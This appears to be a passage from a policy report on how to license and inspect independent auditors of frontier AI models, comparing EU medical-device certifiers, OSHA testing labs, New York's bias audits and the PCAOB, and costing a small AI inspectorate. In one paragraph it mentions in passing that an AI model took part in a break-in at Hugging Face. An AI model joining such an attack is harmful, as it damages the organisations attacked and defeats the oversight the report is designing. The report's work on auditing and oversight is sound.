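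Anthropic has circulated a different draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would avoid the bottleneck of a federal licence, but without another control over quality, it would leave Anthropic and its competitors to decide who is competent to examine them.

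### The breast implants that eight visits missed

Europe has faced both sides of this dilemma in certifying medical devices. A manufacturer of a riskier device, such as a pacemaker or a breast implant, must get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. A certificate from any EU country is valid in all of them, so for years a manufacturer could look for the most lenient certifier in Europe.

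The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before visits. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. By the time the French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010, about 300,000 women in 65 countries had PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison.

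In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. TÜV Rheinland had mostly checked PIP's documents, which were false. An AI compliance auditor that relies on a developer's records could make the same mistake.

Other certifiers were lax without being deceived. In 2012 journalists working with the *British Medical Journal* invented a hip implant similar in design to one that its manufacturer had recalled as dangerous. They found a Czech certifier prepared to approve it.

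The EU then tightened its oversight of certifiers. From 2013 the European Commission asked for surprise visits to manufacturers, and experts from other countries joined national authorities in assessing certifiers. A regulation passed in 2017 made every certifier apply for designation again under stricter rules. Europe had around 80 certifiers at the start of the decade and fewer than 60 by 2017. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had the new designation.

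Those 20 certifiers had to replace some 23,000 old certificates by May 2024. By October 2022, certifiers had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. The Commission feared that hospitals would run short of devices, and in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The number of designated certifiers later recovered to about 50.

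The stricter designation was one cause of the delays. The regulation also demanded more clinical evidence for each device, and the pandemic made site visits difficult. Still, the EU raised the standard for certifiers while increasing their work, without a good forecast of how many would qualify.

AI could have a worse shortage, because Europe started with dozens of experienced certifiers and had old certificates it could extend. Without enough auditors, a government that banned the sale of unaudited frontier models would have to either halt sales or suspend the ban. The sensible precaution is to license auditors before companies are required to hire them, and to give promising applicants a provisional licence for a narrow type of work.

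### Two laboratories become twenty

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, offers a more encouraging example. It requires independent approval of many electrical products that employers use. Until 1988 its rules named two laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. MET, a laboratory in Baltimore, took legal action to end this arrangement, and OSHA replaced the two names with a procedure that any laboratory could use to seek recognition. MET was the first newcomer to be recognised, and about 20 organisations now are.

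A laboratory applies to OSHA for recognition covering particular test standards and sites. OSHA examines the laboratory's equipment and staff and checks that it is independent of manufacturers and of the employers who use the products. OSHA then publishes its preliminary finding so that competitors and the public can object. Recognition lasts five years, and OSHA audits the laboratories during that time.

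Recognising auditors is fairly cheap for the government. In 2010 OSHA considered letting manufacturers vouch for their own products, as European rules often allow, and checking the products after they reached the market. It estimated that this would cost the agency about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for recognising the laboratories that test products, and it kept the laboratory system.

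The small budget slowed decisions. The GAO found in 2012 that OSHA could take years to decide on an application because so few people ran the programme. Few new AI auditors could wait that long. A fixed deadline for decisions would help if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

There is little sign that more competition made the laboratories much more lenient, although it seems to have had that effect on New York's garages. One likely reason is that the laboratories test against detailed published standards, which state how hot a part may become or how much current may leak. A second laboratory can therefore repeat a test and show whether the first was too lenient. Frontier AI has few such standards, so copying OSHA's open approach would bring in competition without this check on leniency.

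### Audits without a gatekeeper in New York

New York City has tried compulsory audits with almost no control over the auditors. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may not use such a tool unless someone independent has audited it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit.

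The audit is mostly arithmetic. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The auditor must have no other involvement with the tool and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but needs no licence, registration or qualification.

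For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that the law requires for job applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing ignored the law or wasn't covered by it.

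Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people in the new auditing business for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found disagreement even about who counted as an auditor, because some firms did the calculations themselves and others sold software that let clients do them. Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years, partly because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a role.

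Licensing the auditors would not have solved this, because most of the trouble came from employers that could decide the law didn't apply to them and from a regulator that rarely checked for violations. The first problem is smaller for frontier AI, because the few large developers are well known. The second could easily recur if Illinois receives its first audit summaries in 2028 and nobody reads the underlying audit work.

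### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly inspected each other, a system known as peer review. Deloitte examined Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report at about the time Enron collapsed. Each large firm knew that one of the others would examine it, so it risked retaliation if it wrote a harsh review.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Any firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the PCAOB. Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects other active firms at least once every three years.

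Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditor's working papers, question its staff and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They don't normally repeat the audit. An audit can therefore fail inspection even if the company's accounts were right, since the auditor may have reached the correct opinion without enough evidence.

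The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality control secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year. It can fine firms, ban individuals from auditing, and revoke a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff had cheated in training exams.

Inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The Big Four's rate was 20% in 2024. These rates overstate how bad the average audit is, because inspectors look for difficult ones, but they still show how much poor work can pass unnoticed in a mature profession with exams, licences and detailed standards.

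There is reasonable evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited US-listed companies, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), he found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings about failing companies, reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and had clients that showed fewer signs of managing their profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the effect of back-checks in Gujarat.

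Oversight also reduced the number of firms in the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left had generally done worse work than the ones that took over their clients, so this loss of choice was partly a benefit. But accounting had enough firms to withstand the loss, while frontier AI has fewer than 600 auditors in total.

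In the PCAOB's worst scandal, KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG improved its files on some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges.

The PCAOB survived the attempt to abolish it in 2025, but it is less protected than it once seemed. Its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. In early 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other members to the five-person board, and approved a budget of about $362 million, about 9% less than the year before. An AI inspectorate that answered to a single minister could lose its leaders in the same way.

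### What would an AI inspectorate do?

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu and colleagues look to other industries for lessons and favour an oversight board that would accredit AI auditors and help them get access. They warn that audits won't hold anyone to account unless someone acts on the results. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to oversee the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

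A clearinghouse that both inspected audits and distributed the money would be efficient, but an evaluator that displeased it could lose its accreditation and its income together. It would be safer to give the two jobs to separate bodies.

An AI inspectorate's first task would be to read auditors' working papers. An inspector could see whether an auditor ran all the tests it reported, why it dropped a line of inquiry, and what it asked the developer for and didn't get. Early drafts would be especially valuable, because an inspector who finds "serious" in the first draft and "notable" in the final report can ask why the wording changed. This would make it riskier for auditors to soften their findings, which few other measures do.

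The FRONTIER Act would require developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The Under Secretary could see them on request, but the Act doesn't require anyone to inspect a regular sample. The bill should say explicitly that supporting materials include drafts and the developer's comments on them.

The second task would be to repeat parts of audits. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding, but a licensed IVO would carry it out, possibly the one that made the finding. Even if the Under Secretary insisted on a different IVO, four organisations that took turns checking each other would soon resemble the accounting firms before 2002. An inspectorate should therefore use its own staff to repeat at least some of the work.

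Repeating an audit takes money as well as access. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Much of this went on analysis by a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. A good repeat would run the same transcripts through another company's model and check whether the results differed. The inspectorate should pay for this itself, so that it doesn't rely on free credits from a developer to check an audit of that developer.

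Someone also has to be able to punish bad work without closing a firm that the market needs. The PCAOB's power to ban individuals is useful here. If a lead auditor at one of four evaluators suppressed a finding, the inspectorate could bar that person for two years and stop the evaluator from accepting new clients until it had improved its controls. Its existing clients would still have an auditor. Fines could be small, since much of the harm to the evaluator would come from publishing them.

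Inspection makes a lower entry bar safer, because a bad auditor that gets in may not stay for long. Officials can also use inspections to learn what to require of auditors. Nobody knows yet whether former developer staff, large teams or particular methods predict a good frontier audit. A government could register auditors now, inspect everyone's first few audits, and base its licence conditions on what it finds. California has chosen nearly the reverse order. Its criteria are due in May 2027, and neither law creates a programme of routine inspection. The drawback of setting conditions later is that some weak auditors would practise in the meantime, so regulators shouldn't let anyone rely on the early reports as proof that a model is safe.

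### Who would inspect the inspectors' friends?

An inspectorate for frontier audits would need only a small staff. Suppose five developers each have two audits a year. Three inspectors spend a month on the files of each audit, and a team of six spends two months in total repeating parts of two audits. That is three and a half person-years of work a year. With managers, lawyers and licensing staff, 15 people might be enough. At $500,000 per person, including overheads, and $400,000 of computing for each repeated audit, the inspectorate would cost about $8.3 million a year, a small fraction of the PCAOB's budget.

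Finding even five technical inspectors is harder than paying them, because the pool of experts is small and many of them know each other. Someone who left METR to inspect its reports would be judging former colleagues and might want to go back. The leaks to KPMG show what can happen when inspectors' most likely next employers are the firms they inspect.

Much of the work of overseeing AI auditors doesn't require rare skills. An experienced inspector of banks or financial audits can tell whether an auditor kept proper records, followed its own plan and changed its conclusions after a meeting with the client. These inspectors have little connection with the AI safety world, which helps make them independent. They would need a technical colleague to explain whether a dropped test mattered.

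An inspectorate could fill its technical posts by recruiting from university departments that work on statistics, security or software testing, and by training people who have never worked for an evaluator or a developer. Training would take a year or two, but it would add to the pool of qualified people. The inspectorate could also borrow staff from foreign institutes such as Britain's AISI for a few months at a time. These staff would be somewhat independent of American evaluators, but AISI shares a good deal of research with METR and Apollo, so its staff would need the same checks.

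The inspectorate would still need to recruit from evaluators at first. It could keep these recruits off their former employer's audits for two years and forbid them to discuss jobs with any organisation they were inspecting. It could also wait until shortly before each inspection to tell inspectors which audit it had selected, so that they had less to leak. A longer ban on leaving to join an evaluator would protect the inspectorate better but make hiring harder. With so few candidates, it could probably ask for no more than one year.
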